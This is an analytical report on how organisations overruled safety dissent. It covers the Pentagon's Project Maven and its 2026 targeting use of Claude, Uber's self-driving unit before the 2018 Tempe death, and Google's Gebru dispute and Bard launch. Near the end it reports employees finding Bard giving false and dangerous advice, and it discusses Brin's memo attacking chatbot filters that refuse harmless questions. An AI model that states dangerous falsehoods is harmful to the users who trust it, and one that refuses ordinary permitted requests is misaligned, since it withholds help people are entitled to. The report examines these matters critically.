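
### Breaking policy but not the law

According to Manson, Cukor told his team not to break the law but did not mind so much if they broke policy. Some team members said they cut corners wherever they could.

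The colonel had a case for not following every rule. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes how rules piled up over decades, with each cost overrun or failed program prompting new ones. An officer who obeyed them all might have delivered nothing by December 2017. But a rule that looks pointless may be the only remaining record of what an earlier team learned from a failure.

But some of the most important limits on military AI are policies. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard is vaguer than military leaders' frequent promise that a human will always be in the loop. The cut corners Manson describes involved cybersecurity and internal process checks, not the use of force. Still, a team that follows Cukor's rule needs another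 way to tell a purchasing procedure from a limit on killing, and in practice the person with the deadline makes that judgment.

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined four contracts and one cooperative agreement and concluded that Cukor's team had managed them according to federal rules. But the team had not formally documented its monitoring procedures, and it supplied written ones only after auditors discussed the problem with its staff.

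According to the report, the Army's contracting officer also appointed Cukor, Maven's chief, as technical monitor for every one of these awards, to help an Army laboratory official oversee the contractors' work. Cukor was a reasonable choice because he understood the technology, but he was also helping to check work that he badly wanted to succeed.

### Who objected, and to what

Inside Maven, "getting Cukor-ed" meant having to work at the colonel's pace and on his instructions. Some people who hated him at the time now consider it one of the best periods of their lives. Cukor's critics had quite different complaints, but accounts of such a person easily become a fight between a visionary and a dull headquarters. Pollard, in *Guns Don't Kill People…And Neither Do Robots (Yet)*, finds that Manson's book sometimes does this.

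Operators doubted that the software worked. This objection was the easiest to settle, because the algorithm could be improved and the operators could see the results for themselves.

Procurement officials objected to how Cukor bought software. He paid for it as a product under continuous development and let vendors keep ownership of their core platforms. Officials who thought the government was paying for research wanted it to own the results. In *AI is a tool for the American worker, not his replacement*, Sankar and Hart attribute the objections to inertia and pettiness, but both work for Palantir, which had a great deal to gain from Cukor's view. The officials may have been protecting their own authority, but they also had a real concern. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official, warns that a vendor the military cannot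 do without may raise prices or stop improving its product.

Other people accused Cukor of favoring Palantir. He had known the company since about 2009, spent hours there on Friday nights and, by Manson's account, always expected it to win the competition for the Smart System. He strongly denies any favoritism, and Manson understands that no investigation upheld the claim. The inspector general's evaluation does not settle the question, because it covered only awards to ECS Federal, MORSE Corporation and Carnegie Mellon University.

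Sankar and Hart also describe much wilder accusations. An anonymous five-page letter alleged that Cukor kept bags of government money at home and illegally housed foreigners in his basement. An Army officer investigated and faulted him only for failing to enforce respect for rank. Naval investigators found nothing incriminating. The accusations still kept him off the promotion list, and he retired as a colonel. This is his side of the story, told by allies, but it matches what happened to many earlier champions. It also suggests how personal attacks can harm safety dissent. A leader who has spent two years answering such accusations has good reason to expect malice in the next complaint, even if it concerns a dangerous fault.

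Cukor liked a certain kind of dissent, and boasted of captains who would "happily tell off a colonel or general" who was wrong. Ethical objections seem to have been less welcome. An influential member of the team used to say that people who can build AI build it, and people who can't build it talk about AI ethics. He later explained that he feared badly performing AI more than unethical AI. Even so, a junior engineer could easily conclude that raising a moral concern would make them look technically weak.

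People inside the military had such worries too. During the first months in Ukraine, some Maven users thought the United States was going too far, while others wanted to give the Ukrainians everything possible. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps, later agreed that Maven was a weapons system and predicted that "all this stuff will become automated". Manson found that the decision cycle had originally involved humans at six points. With the Smart System, computers were replacing them at three of these points, and humans only supervised at a fourth. A commander still made the final decision to strike, but one officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions ("Accept. Accept. Accept.") in quick succession.

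### The Google protest

Cukor had wanted Google on the project from the beginning. DeepMind, the company's best-known AI laboratory, did not respond to him, and Google Brain, another research group, showed little interest. Google Cloud was looking for customers and agreed to take part. It supplied computer vision algorithms, and Cukor hoped it would also build what Manson calls a Google Earth for war.

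Many Google employees learned of their company's role only in 2018. Thousands protested, and they opposed any involvement in "the business of war" in a letter to the chief executive that April. By early June, Google had decided not to renew the contract. It then announced AI principles, including a promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance.

Google's algorithms continued to support Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought it and ended its Maven work. Microsoft and Amazon were willing to do the work Google refused. Cukor called Palantir, flew out to see its engineers and persuaded them to build the map he had wanted from Google. In 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons, and it now embraces national security work.

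The protest, an example of what Hirschman called voice, worked on Google but not on the Pentagon. Employees changed Google's policy for nearly seven years because many of them objected together and a software company depends on its engineers. They had no such leverage over Cukor, who could find another supplier and replaced Google with a company that had far fewer reservations about war.

The employees were largely right about where Maven was heading. Manson concludes that campaigners' fears, including that AI would be used on drones and perhaps missiles, were well founded, though the Pentagon had not made those plans public. Her evidence cannot settle the moral question of whether it is wrong to build such systems.

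Many technology companies have since avoided a repeat by placing government work in one part of the business and letting employees who dislike it work elsewhere. Objectors no longer have to choose between their consciences and their jobs. But the people who then work on military projects have already accepted them, so fewer people with doubts are close enough to notice specific problems.

### Does delay cost lives?

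Maven's supporters reply that caution kills people too. In 2021, during the US withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians. Maven played no part in it. One member of the Maven team later wrote on LinkedIn that the ten would have lived if nobody had delayed the effort to use AI to analyze drone video, and he blamed Google's resistance.

This is hard to accept because Google's algorithms remained in use into 2020, and other large companies had joined the program by then. It is also unclear what the software would have changed. A detector might have helped if the drone crew had overlooked somebody near the target, but it can label a person or a car without helping anyone decide whether that person is an enemy.

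Another Maven veteran saw US forces fire on their own side in 2011 and believes an algorithm would never have taken that shot. "The machine can't be worse than a human," he told Manson. In Somalia, however, the machine often performed worse than the people operating it, and they unplugged it. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained that people always promise AI will save lives and "don't really specify how".

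The general point about delay still holds, and Ukraine is the best evidence for it. Before 2022, its military took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system. It can now do so in as little as two weeks. Steckler accepts that a country fighting for survival can lose as many lives by waiting as by rushing, but he applies this only to cheap systems that people still control and that soldiers can abandon when they fail. Rushing can also cause delay. The US missile defense system THAAD failed tests for years after 1995, and its manufacturer blamed rushed development and poor quality control. The first unit entered service in 2008.

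Any count of lives also has to account for the extra strikes that faster targeting makes possible. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit from under a hundred a day to a thousand. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, raised it to five thousand. If commanders used all of that capacity, the share of strikes that are mistaken would have to fall by about 98 percent to keep the daily number of mistakes the same.

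### Cukor's rule becomes official

Several Maven veterans returned to the Pentagon under the second Trump administration and pushed for faster adoption of AI. In May 2025, the department cut the staff of its operational test office by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. The law still requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions, but the cuts removed most of the people who oversee those tests. Two former directors of the office warned that troops could receive "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most".

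On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now also calls itself the Department of War, sent senior leaders a new AI strategy. It was one of three memoranda setting what Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) calls a wartime-speed agenda. The strategy says "speed wins" and creates a Barrier Removal Board, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery. Hegseth listed testing and evaluation among the areas where barriers now count as "operational risks", as Air University reported, and promised to blow those barriers up.

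A board now enforces Cukor's distinction between law and policy. This is an improvement in one respect, because identifiable officials decide whether to grant a waiver, while a colonel who quietly bypasses a rule may leave no record. But an official who wants to keep an internal testing rule must now defend it to people assigned to remove delays. NASA's engineers faced a similar reversal of the burden of proof before the loss of *Columbia*. Manson said in March 2026 that the push for speed includes a requirement for testing, but that outsiders need examples of what the testing looks like.

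Cukor now gives similar advice to companies. He says executives avoid questions such as "Which reviews can be eliminated?" In the same article, he admits that Maven's skeptics "were not wrong to be skeptical", given the Pentagon's record of late and disappointing technology. He does not explain how an executive would tell a useless review from a necessary one.

### Iran and the dispute with Anthropic

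US forces used Maven on a much larger scale in the 2026 war with Iran. They struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. Steckler judges that this speed did not bring strategic success.

On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 160 people, most of them schoolgirls. A preliminary military inquiry found that outdated intelligence was the likely cause. Investigators had not established whether AI played any part, and people have made the same kind of mistake without it. Still, a faster targeting process leaves people less time to notice that a database entry is ten years old. In *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare* (Albergotti, 2026), Cukor said he expected a review of where humans belong in the process. He had earlier spoken to Manson about "dark parts" of the technology and wondered whether Americans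 were its best custodians.

By then Maven also included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Claude helped users plan operations, match weapons to targets and prepare targets for approval. Anthropic had been the first AI company to offer its model on the Pentagon's classified networks, but it refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It considered language models too unreliable for such weapons.

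Pentagon officials answered that they did not conduct mass domestic surveillance and already had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. Manson reports that the negotiations came down partly to the word "appropriate". The January strategy had called for contracts that permit "any lawful use". A company that accepts this wording has to rely on the law and on whatever policy the department keeps. The administration has since ordered the directive to be updated by September 2026, so Anthropic had some reason to want its limits in a contract.

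The Pentagon also has a serious argument. An essay in Fortune (2026) treats the dispute as a question of who decides how the military uses advanced AI. Voters can remove a president but not a company's leaders, and a military that has built a supplier's model into its operations could be bound by that company's judgment in a war. The department could have dealt with that risk by changing suppliers, but it instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

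In March 2026, a federal judge halted the designation. The judge called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" and observed that the department could simply stop using Claude. OpenAI had made its own agreement within hours of the blacklisting, on terms Manson believes were somewhat more permissive. Google was also more willing to accept the Pentagon's demands. Both companies faced criticism and resignations.

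Bateman points out that the argument had moved a long way since 2018. Google's protesters did not want their company to support killing directly, whereas Anthropic accepted such work and refused only a particular way of doing it. Anthropic even entered a Pentagon prize contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, though the Pentagon did not select it.

Even limits written into a contract would be hard to enforce. Manson says no supplier can see everything the military does with its tools on classified networks. Google's employees could at least find out that their company was working on Maven. Anthropic's employees know that the military uses Claude, but they could not tell from inside the company whether an operator had violated one of Anthropic's limits.

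## Uber's self-driving unit before the fatal crash of 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The two men most responsible for Uber's haste, chief executive Travis Kalanick and engineer Anthony Levandowski, had left the company in 2017, but their successors were still rushing. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager, warned executives by email that the testing was unsafe.

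The official record is unusually full. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, obtained the car's data and video and interviewed Uber's staff for its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The race with Google

Kalanick said that Uber had to at least tie for first place in offering driverless taxis or it would be "no longer a thing", according to Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022). He believed that human drivers could never compete on cost. In 2015 he hired 40 experts from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics department to start the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), which grew to more than 1,000 employees.

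Levandowski left Google's self-driving project, now called Waymo, in early 2016 and founded a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought a few months later. Waymo sued, calling the arrangement a plot to take its trade secrets, as Axios' *Uber releases the Travis Kalanick and Anthony Levandowski text messages* (2017) explained. Levandowski had told Kalanick that they needed "to take all the shortcuts we can find", The Verge reported. He had also complained to Google co-founder Larry Page about the Google team's "risk aversion and lack of urgency". In February 2016 Kalanick agreed with him that "second place is first looser [sic]", according to the Associated Press' *Ex-Uber CEO Weaves Tale Of Google Betrayal In Legal Battle*.

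Uber's conduct in San Francisco is better evidence than the text messages, because Waymo's lawyers picked messages that would embarrass Uber and people boast in texts. In December 2016, Uber tested cars there without the permit California required. When people saw the cars run red lights, Uber blamed a human driver, but Fortune (2018) reported that the software was at fault. California revoked the cars' registrations. Within hours, Arizona's governor welcomed Uber on Twitter. He required no application for testing, and Uber trucked the cars to Arizona.

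Levandowski and Kalanick both lost their roles for reasons other than how Uber tested its cars. Levandowski lost control of the project in April 2017 over the trade-secret allegations, and investors forced Kalanick out in June after a series of scandals.

### A ride for the new chief executive

Eric Meyhofer, a hardware engineer from the Carnegie Mellon group, took over ATG. Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive later that summer, considered closing the unit, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Boing Boing (2018). He decided to keep it, but ATG's leaders still felt they had to impress him. They planned to take him on a demonstration ride around April 2018 and to hold a large public demonstration at the end of the year. Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees and read internal documents, reported that people called the ride "Dara's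 ride".

Uber's cars were far from ready. In one week of March 2017, human drivers had to take over once every 0.8 miles, according to leaked documents reported by Morris (2017). A year later, ATG was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between takeovers, while Waymo reported nearly 5,600 in California (Wakabayashi, 2018, *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash*). Differences in how companies count takeovers and which roads they drive on can hardly explain such a large gap.

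Managers still wanted the cars to cover more miles. Employees recalled leaders demanding that operators "crush miles", and Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, called the targets "pretty purposely outrageous goals". By late 2017 the cars were covering 84,000 miles a week. Uber later admitted that some of its progress measures had created "perverse incentives". If managers value miles driven without human help, an operator has a reason not to take the wheel even when the car needs help.

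In November 2017 a product document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for the year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. They later restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

Some employees suspected a connection, since a car that reacts less also rides more smoothly. The engineers instead said they feared that a false alarm would make the car stop suddenly in traffic. Their fear was reasonable, because another vehicle hit the test car from behind in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents that ATG recorded in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. But their solution depended on an alert person in the driver's seat, and ATG had just made it harder for that person to stay alert.

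### From two operators to one

Until the fall of 2017, two people rode in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded the software's mistakes on a laptop. ATG then gave both jobs to one person, who recorded problems on a tablet. Uber told the NTSB that the tablet had simplified the work and that the change let it run more cars. Some employees heard that the aim was to save on labor, but Uber denies that cost played a part. The change also doubled the miles two operators could log, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*.

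Barentine said companies typically used solo operators only with more mature software, and that his colleagues in training were all "very uneasy". The problems they feared soon appeared. On his first day alone, an operator in Pittsburgh took a photo at a red light and reported himself. Video showed that he kept typing after the car started moving, which he did not remember. In Tempe, the operator who had designed the office poster against phone use photographed a plane's contrail. Uber fired both men, who said they would never have done it with a colleague in the car.

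People stop checking a machine that usually works, which researchers call automation complacency. They tend to monitor the machine less well as it improves, so better software could make a lone operator less reliable.

### Miller's email

Miller, an operations manager, had worked on Google's self-driving cars before joining Uber. On March 13, 2018, shortly before he left for another job, he sent an 890-word email to Meyhofer, software vice president Jon Thomason and five other executives and lawyers. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018) made the email public.

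He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of poor behavior by the operator or the software. In February, this had happened nearly every other day. He thought that several operators had not been properly vetted or trained, and that ATG rarely fired people for repeated bad driving. One car had driven along a sidewalk, and staff had "essentially ignored" this until he spoke up. According to longer extracts in Gizmodo, he added that Waymo might have grounded its whole fleet for weeks after such an incident.

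Miller reported a much higher rate of damage than the NTSB's list of 37 incidents would suggest. But that list covers only cars in autonomous mode, and Miller also complained about the operators' own driving. The Information checked his claims with 20 current and former employees.

Miller wanted ATG to train operators better and put a second one back in each car. He also thought ATG could cut its fleet by as much as 85 percent and still get the safety data it needed, according to Smart Cities Dive. If he was right, Uber was learning little from most of the driving while putting the public at risk. Drivers also complained that they went around in circles while their feedback changed nothing, and an analyst in Pittsburgh was baffled by the number of loops. ATG's cars had already made about 50,000 trips on the route where Herzberg died.

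Reportedly, none of the executives replied. Miller's superior told him the team would look into the matter. Business Insider also described an angry email that a lead safety driver sent Meyhofer a couple of days before the crash. This may have been Miller's email or a second warning. Its sources said Meyhofer had been showing frustration with people he considered naysayers.

The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch warned that a specific joint might fail if the shuttle launched that morning. Miller's warning came almost as late, but it was easier to put off because it described a pattern.

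### The last 5.6 seconds

The car approached Herzberg at about 44 mph on a road with a 45 mph limit. It had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The NTSB reconstructed what the car's software did next.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg. The software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path. |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object, "other", which the software treats as stationary. |
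| 4.2 | The software classifies her as a vehicle again, still stationary. |
| 3.9 | It predicts that this "vehicle" will continue along the next lane. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | It switches several times between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a stationary bicycle, then predicts that the bicycle will continue along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | It returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her. |
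| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second pause begins. |
| 0.2 | The pause ends. The car sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually. |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph. |

The car detected Herzberg early enough. But the software predicted an object's movement partly from its earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. As a result, it tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds as she walked across the road, but didn't predict that she would cross.

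The software also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Another part of ATG was meanwhile using motorized dummies to train operators for jaywalkers, whom the operators met routinely. An engineer told Business Insider that teams often did not know when another team had disabled a feature or when a feature had failed on the test track.

The pause at 1.2 seconds resulted from the rule against emergency maneuvers. During the pause, the software withheld braking while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act, but it did not alert her. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, not just to soften the impact.

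Removing the pause alone would not have saved Herzberg, because Uber also limited how quickly braking force could increase. The brakes took 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum force Uber allowed, so braking immediately would have slowed the car by only around 10 mph.

Volvo had built the car with its own automatic emergency braking, but ATG turned this off in autonomous mode because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided a collision in 17, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors, but in a British research center's test with a dummy, the system also either avoided the collision or greatly reduced the speed. By December 2018 ATG had changed its radar frequency and could run both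 systems together.

Only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, could still have prevented the crash. She had spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

A camera had filmed Vasquez throughout, but managers seldom reviewed the recordings, and her supervisor told investigators he had never watched hers. Managers had reason to check them, because ATG had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018.

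Most of these decisions had a sensible technical or practical reason, but nobody at ATG had the full-time job of assessing how much protection remained after all of them.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It said ATG contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency, all of which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture". It also faulted Arizona's oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine.

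ATG had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, also managed safety, so the same person was responsible for keeping the cars running and for judging whether they should run.

Brad Templeton, in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, agrees that the safety driver mattered most, because every prototype makes dangerous mistakes. But he blames Uber's managers and procedures for putting a negligent person alone in that seat. This is fairer than blaming Vasquez first and the company second, because her misconduct, though serious, was the kind of failure ATG had already seen in other operators.

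Vasquez was the only one charged with a crime. An Arizona prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all road tests after the crash and commissioned internal and external reviews. It said the reviews had covered Miller's concerns. When testing resumed in December 2018, ATG's cars drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each carried two operators, and a new camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

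Engineers removed the braking pause and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash. ATG also created a safety department independent of its development and testing teams. Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to be suspended, which is a weaker power than being able to suspend it.

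Some employees doubted that much had changed, telling Business Insider in 2018 that most of the same leaders remained and that the safety team had mostly been compiling a list of terms. Uber replied that the team was also working on tests. That September, Meyhofer's senior staff heard that they needed "to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019".

### Would acting on the email have saved Herzberg?

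Grounding the fleet on March 13 would have prevented this death. Miller's milder proposals would probably have prevented it too. ATG had 254 operators and 40 cars in Tempe, so it could have put two operators in each car within days by parking some of the cars. A second operator would have made it much harder for Vasquez to watch a show, and might also have seen Herzberg. Cutting the fleet by 85 percent would have left six of the 40 cars, and Vasquez's trip might not have happened.

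Better training could not have taken effect in five days. None of these steps would have fixed the software, so a later crash would have remained possible until the engineers changed how it tracked people and braked.

ATG had months to act on safety concerns before the crash. Staff had worried about solo operators since the previous fall, and engineers had objected in November to putting ride comfort ahead of safety fixes. Miller's long email, sent five days before the crash, was the last chance to act on these concerns. If it had been the first warning, promising a review would not have been obviously reckless.

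Uber's haste did not help it compete either. Waymo, whose caution had exasperated Levandowski, launched a commercial robotaxi service in Arizona in December 2018. Uber had planned to start one there sooner but canceled the plan after the crash. It agreed to sell ATG in 2020.

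## Google from 2020 to 2025: pressure to ship without a dominant leader

Google is a better test than Uber of whether safety dissent can be overruled without a dominant leader. Uber kept rushing after Kalanick and Levandowski left, but at a pace they had set. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is a salaried manager with a reputation for caution, and until late 2022 the company kept its chatbots away from the public. In March 2023 it released the chatbot Bard, although two Google reviewers had recommended blocking it.

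### The paper and the two exits

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, about a dozen researchers who mainly published papers. The team had no authority over products but could sometimes persuade the people who did. According to Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021), a quiet chat with an engineer led Gmail to stop suggesting replies that assumed engineers were men. The team also helped convince Google to restrict its face recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers.

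Google already used a language model in its search engine by September 2020, when forty employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Nobody had invited Gebru's team. That month she began a paper on the technology's risks with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) mostly surveyed earlier research. It reported that training the models used a great deal of energy, and that the datasets had become too large for anyone to clean or even document, so the models absorbed racist and sexist language. It recommended weighing these problems first, choosing data carefully and exploring research that did not depend on ever larger models.

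Google and Gebru disagree about how the review went. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that reviewers received the paper a day before its deadline, though they needed two weeks. He also said the paper ignored newer work on saving energy and reducing bias. Gebru wrote that she had asked more than 30 researchers for comments and had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before she started writing. Both emails appear in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

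In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She gave Gebru's manager a list of the paper's faults and told him to read it to Gebru but not to send it. Gebru replied with six pages of answers and asked how she could revise the paper. When Kacholia repeated the order, Gebru offered to take her own name off if Google told her who had reviewed the work and made future reviews more open. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had time to prepare her team. She also emailed an internal list for women, calling the company's diversity programs a waste of time.

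The next day Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment at once, citing the second email. Google has always said that Gebru resigned. "I hadn't resigned," she wrote on Twitter, as quoted by Information Age. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that she had asked to negotiate a last day after her vacation. The fairest account seems to be that she threatened to resign and Google treated the threat as a resignation, on a date she had not chosen. Misbar's *Google's Prominent AI Researcher Resigned* (2020) reported that Pichai apologized a week later for how the company had handled her departure but kept to Google's version.

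Mitchell then ran a script to collect notes from her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on February 19. It said she had broken its code of conduct and taken confidential documents. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

These exits are an imperfect example of safety dissent. The paper contained no request that Google stop a launch, and the quarrel was also about race, sex and Gebru's manner with colleagues. Dean's complaint about the short notice may have been fair. But authors usually fix missing citations by adding them, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper. The published version lists one author as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and omits three other members of the Google team, though Bender (2021) credited them in a talk, *On the dangers of stochastic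 parrots*.

Engineers at Naval Reactors argued with each other in writing, whereas Gebru had to answer anonymous critics about a document she was not allowed to have.

Google's handling of the dispute probably discouraged dissent more than the loss of one paper did. Google told its researchers that sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. "It was a scary time," former researcher Nyalleng Moorosi told Bloomberg, whose investigation appeared in Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Another former employee said managers had discouraged work on fairness so persistently that it affected a performance review.

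### Two champions who could not get a release

Two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, told colleagues that a chatbot they had built would change how people searched the internet. They pushed Google to let outside researchers use it and tried to add it to the company's voice assistant, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. They made little headway. Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release.

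That was still the policy in the fall of 2022. Four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president for research, said it would not be responsible for Google to let people mass-produce material with such systems "without any controls" (Fortune, 2023).

In December Google's leaders declared a "code red". They also proposed a "green lane" to shorten the assessment of possible harms, according to a news story reposted by Kowatek. Employees told Bloomberg that leaders expected the public to forgive a new product's faults if Google called it an experiment.

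Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the Advanced Technology Review Council that Pichai was pushing hard for releases. Google had created the council, a panel of executives, after the 2018 protest over Project Maven. According to Jen Gennai, who attended the meeting and ran the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, Walker said, "This is the company priority," asked for the executives' concerns and added, "Let's get in line." Gennai later described the meeting to her staff, and The New York Times heard a recording of her account. Its article appears in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

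Gennai then told her own group that some compromises might be necessary. Google scores products on their readiness for release. A product would still need 100 percent on child safety, but 80 or 85 percent on fairness, meaning low bias, might now be enough instead of 99.

### Bard's risk review

Google announced Bard in February 2023, and the chatbot made a factual error in its first public demonstration. Employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched". John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed that Bard had not been ready to be a product, Business Insider reported. Pichai asked every employee to spend two to four hours testing Bard.

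One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another found that its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third thought its scuba advice could kill somebody. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message that began "Bard is worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it.

In March, two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release. What happened next depends on whom one believes.

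The Times's sources said Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation. Gennai told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to judge whether Bard should proceed, because it was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the evaluation. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21.

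Gennai's defense is plausible, but if the reviewers could not say "do not launch", the process had no place for their most important conclusion, which is a worse problem than one manager's edits. Neither of her published replies makes clear whether senior leaders knew that two reviewers had wanted to stop the release. Naval Reactors' rules would have required her to send the reviewers' opinion up along with her own.

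The "experiment" label warned users to expect mistakes. According to Gennai, it also took the question of whether to proceed out of the internal review. A limited trial deserves a lighter review than a full launch, but Google was already planning to put the same kind of AI into its search engine.

The reviewers had correctly predicted that Bard would state falsehoods. But neither newspaper reported that anyone had been hurt by following its advice, and the disclaimers and limited access may have helped prevent harm. Some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others argued, as Cukor had for Maven, that a new technology improves faster once real people use it. Blocking Bard also would not have kept unreliable chatbots away from the public, because ChatGPT was already available. One reason to hold Bard back was that Google's users were used to trusting the company for facts.

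### How a competitor took the champion's place

ChatGPT proved that the public wanted a chatbot and turned senior Google executives who had resisted releasing one into sponsors of a release. De Freitas and Shazeer had been unable to do either. The executives' reversal fits Posen's view that large organizations change after a defeat. ChatGPT also created a deadline that nobody at Google had set, so nobody there could be persuaded to drop it. Google's reviewers had no way to slow down OpenAI, unlike the Navy, which could refuse to promote Rickover.

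A competitor's product created pressure to ship, but people at Google responded with ordinary authority, and that included editing a risk evaluation. Pichai set the priority, Walker announced it to the executives and Gennai adjusted the standards. None of them needed devoted followers, because they were free to set aside the reviewers' advice.

The reviewers had no authority to stop a launch, so their influence had depended on executives being in no hurry. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers and cloud computing deals, which had their own process. Projects in a few sensitive areas, such as biometrics and children, did need a review by Gennai's group. Staff responsible for safety and ethics said managers had told them not to get in the way of the new AI tools, and some had concluded that speaking up was futile.

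Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was much closer to being a champion than Pichai was. The summer before Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February, he decided that OpenAI's technology was ready and pressed every product team to adopt it. Microsoft's story is sometimes treated as the same as Google's because it released the chatbot despite similar internal worries and laid off the remaining members of an ethics team in March.

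### Brin comes back

Google co-founder Sergey Brin stepped back from daily work in 2019, but by 2023 he was in the office three or four days a week and reportedly had a say in some hiring, according to Fortune (2025). His presence makes Google a less clear example of a company without a dominant leader, though the accounts of the Bard decision attribute the pressure to Pichai, not to Brin.

In February 2025, Brin told the staff working on Gemini, the family of models that succeeded Bard's, that "the final race to AGI is afoot" (AGI is AI that at least matches human abilities). He recommended coming in every weekday and called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity". Under the heading "No punting", he complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters" and wrote, "we can't keep building nanny products". The Verge published the full text in *Google's cofounder tells AI staff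 to stop 'building nanny products'* and noted that Brin's only formal role at the time was his board seat.

Some filters refuse harmless questions, and engineers can fix those without making a model more dangerous. The memo did not order anyone to remove a particular safeguard, but an employee who wanted to add a filter the following week would have known what Brin, a co-founder with influence over hiring, thought of filters. Pichai had already told staff that the company needed to "move faster", according to PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks*, so Brin added to existing pressure. A year later Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI division Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that the founders' hands-on return had "been fantastic".

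### Who approves a release in 2026

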